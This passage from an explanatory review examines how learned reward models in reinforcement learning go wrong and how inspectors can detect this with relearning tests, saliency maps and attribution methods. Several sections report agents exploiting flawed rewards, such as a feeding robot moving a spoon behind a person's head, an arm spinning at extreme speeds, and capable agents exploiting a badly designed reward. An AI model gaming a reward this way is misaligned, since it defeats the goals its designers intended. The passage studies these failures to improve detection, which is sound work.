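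Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a better original agent produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent needs this information most at the start, when it behaves badly. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

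Another experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent should stay in the inner room. The original agents did, so the reward models had little training data from the outer room, and some gave very high rewards to cells there. Some new agents did substantially better than the original ones, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero.

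Averaging five reward models removed the problem, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The false peaks tend to occur in different places in different networks. If one of the five gives 20 to an unfamiliar cell and the others give 0, the average is 4, below the 10 that the best cells in this grid are worth. The original agents performed about the same with one reward model or five, so their behaviour did not reveal the difference.

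Gleave and colleagues found the same kind of failure in rewards learned from demonstrations. In their maze, two agents trained alongside such rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, however, McKinney and colleagues found that longer training did not noticeably harm the new agents, even though the EPIC distance from the true reward eventually increased. They also warn that their remedies may not work in more complex tasks.

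### High accuracy for the wrong reasons

Averaging several models doesn't help if the data lead them all to the same mistake. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such mistakes in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They added random actions to an expert's behaviour to get examples of varying quality, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They then compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one, averaging over three runs.

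| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

People usually object to judging a reward by the agent it trains because the training may have gone wrong. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by using the learned reward to score the behaviour of two agents. In the reaching task, the agent that mostly failed scored 45.0 and the one that mostly succeeded scored 3.4, so training had found the behaviour that the learned reward favours.

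The feeding task shows how a learned reward can be accurate on most examples but wrong elsewhere. In almost all the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward should penalise |d|, but the model learned to penalise d, which is identical as long as the spoon stays in front. At d = −0.2, behind the head, the correct penalty is 0.2, while the learned reward gives a bonus of 0.2. The robot therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the head. An inspector who thought to test a hand-made input with the spoon behind the head would have found this mistake.

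In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds outside the reward model's training data. Removing such irrelevant features from the input helped a lot, but removing relevant ones was very harmful. When the feeding model's input left out the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

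Noise in the preferences made the agents worse without lowering the reward model's accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. The EPIC comparison depended on which steps were included. On the steps used to train the reward models, the models trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those trained without noise, but they were farther away on the steps that agents took during reinforcement learning. The inspector therefore had to train an agent to know which steps to include, although avoiding that training is one advantage of using a distance.

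Retraining has limits too. These experiments all measured success with a known true reward, but in practice a person would have to watch the new agents and judge them. A new agent may also behave well only because it is too weak to find the reward's fault. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents sometimes did worse on the true reward because they were better at exploiting a badly designed one. A reward that mistakenly assigns 0.5 to cell 1 would pass any relearning test in the original corridor, since even an agent that optimizes it perfectly moves right.

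### Checking the saliency method

A saliency map may look convincing for reasons unrelated to the reward model. If a picture contains only an agent and a goal, a program that outlines every object will highlight both, and its output will look like the saliency map of a reward model that compares their positions.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes two tests. The first replaces a network's weights with random numbers. Because the weights store what the network has learned, this should change any map that explains the network. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. In a deep network, the test randomises the layers cumulatively or one at a time and compares each new map with the original. The second test retrains the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

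*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. An inspector can run the first test on a reward model without collecting new data, so it is an easy way to reject a bad method.

However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result varies with the images. On tasks designed so that several objects appear but only one determines the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result also depends on how one randomises the weights.

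Passing doesn't show that a map is correct either, only that it depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and took this to suggest that they highlight what the model really sees. But the gradient of the earlier corridor model with a steep curve around x₅ = 0.5 also depends on the weights, and that model's map is almost blank when the agent is in cell 5.

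### What no attribution can tell

Other limits apply to whole classes of methods. An attribution method divides a model's output for a given input among the input features. It is complete if the shares add up to the difference between that output and the average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if each feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for the individual models. Shapley values have both properties.

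*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, such an attribution gives no information about how the model behaves near the input. Suppose a reward depends only on a car's speed, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and all three speeds are equally common in the reference inputs.

| Reward model | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Average | Attribution to speed at speed 1 |
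|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

Both models get an attribution of 1, but driving faster raises the reward under A and lowers it under B. Someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess which model they have. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and do show the local slope. An inspector can also tell the models apart directly by changing the speed and reading the new output. The assumption about rich models is essential, because if the reward were known to be a straight-line function of speed, the attribution at speed 2 would equal the slope of the line.

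When two features nearly always occur together, equally accurate models may rely on either of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calls this the Rashomon property and proves that no ranking of features by importance can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. One model relies more on the first feature and another relies more on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between models unless it leaves the two features unranked.

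In the earlier example of drivers who stop for people with dogs, one training run might produce a reward model that relies on the people, and another might produce one that relies on the dogs. Each ranking could be right about its own model. Under the theorem, an inspector could still learn which feature a finished reward model uses, but couldn't tell from the ranking which feature the drivers cared about.

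### People who read the explanations

Even a correct picture is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusion. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent. The participants watched it play a simple strategy game and then described how they thought it worked. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars with the agent's predictions for each type of reward, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. This is a reason not to rely on saliency maps by themselves, although groups of about 31 people were small enough that the study could have missed a small benefit from the maps or the bars alone.

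Understanding a reward is also hard to define. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which some participants had to identify the agent's best course of action, while those in another experiment judged how helpful and intelligent a robot seemed. The paper concludes that there is no comprehensive way to assess people's understanding of rewards. A person may find an explanation helpful and still predict the agent's behaviour wrongly, so neither kind of question can replace the other.

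Newer studies measure what people do with an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants either read which feature a robot was unsure about or watched the robot act on its current reward, then gave it new demonstrations. The researchers trained a reward function on each person's demonstrations and used the true reward to score the behaviour it selected. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons instead of demonstrations, with ten questions per task, and separately tests whether the explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. These designs test whether an explanation improves the feedback a person gives, which differs somewhat from whether it helps an inspector find faults in a reward model. To test that, one could plant a fault in half of a set of reward models and count how many faulty ones people find and how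 many sound ones they reject.

Participants may not resemble real inspectors either. The two studies in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) had 115 and 49 participants, most of whom rated their own knowledge of AI as low. An engineer might interpret the same pictures better or, knowing what the model was supposed to learn, might trust them too much.

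### Why the pictures are still worth drawing

Even so, pictures take little computation to produce. A complete heatmap of the 100 × 100 map takes 10,000 outputs from the reward model, and a gradient map takes one calculation per input. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 new agents for every setting they compared, and they still couldn't tell from the results which part of the reward was wrong.

Finding a fault also requires much less evidence than ruling one out. One picture that shows a higher reward for a spoon behind someone's head than for one at the mouth is enough to justify a closer look, however many other pictures seem fine. The inspector still has to check that shaping doesn't explain the difference, but that is a specific question that can be answered. Michaud and colleagues claim only that their methods can help find faults, not that they can rule them out.

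Pictures can also explain a failure that another test has found. Tien and colleagues knew from a 10% success rate that their reaching reward was bad, but not why the arm was spinning. A gradient map showed that the reward increased slightly with joint speed, and a second plot showed that the agent reached very high speeds. Together, the plots explain how such a small effect came to dominate the total reward. Removing the speeds from the input and training again would test this explanation. When the researchers removed all the irrelevant features, including these speeds, the agent's performance improved drastically.
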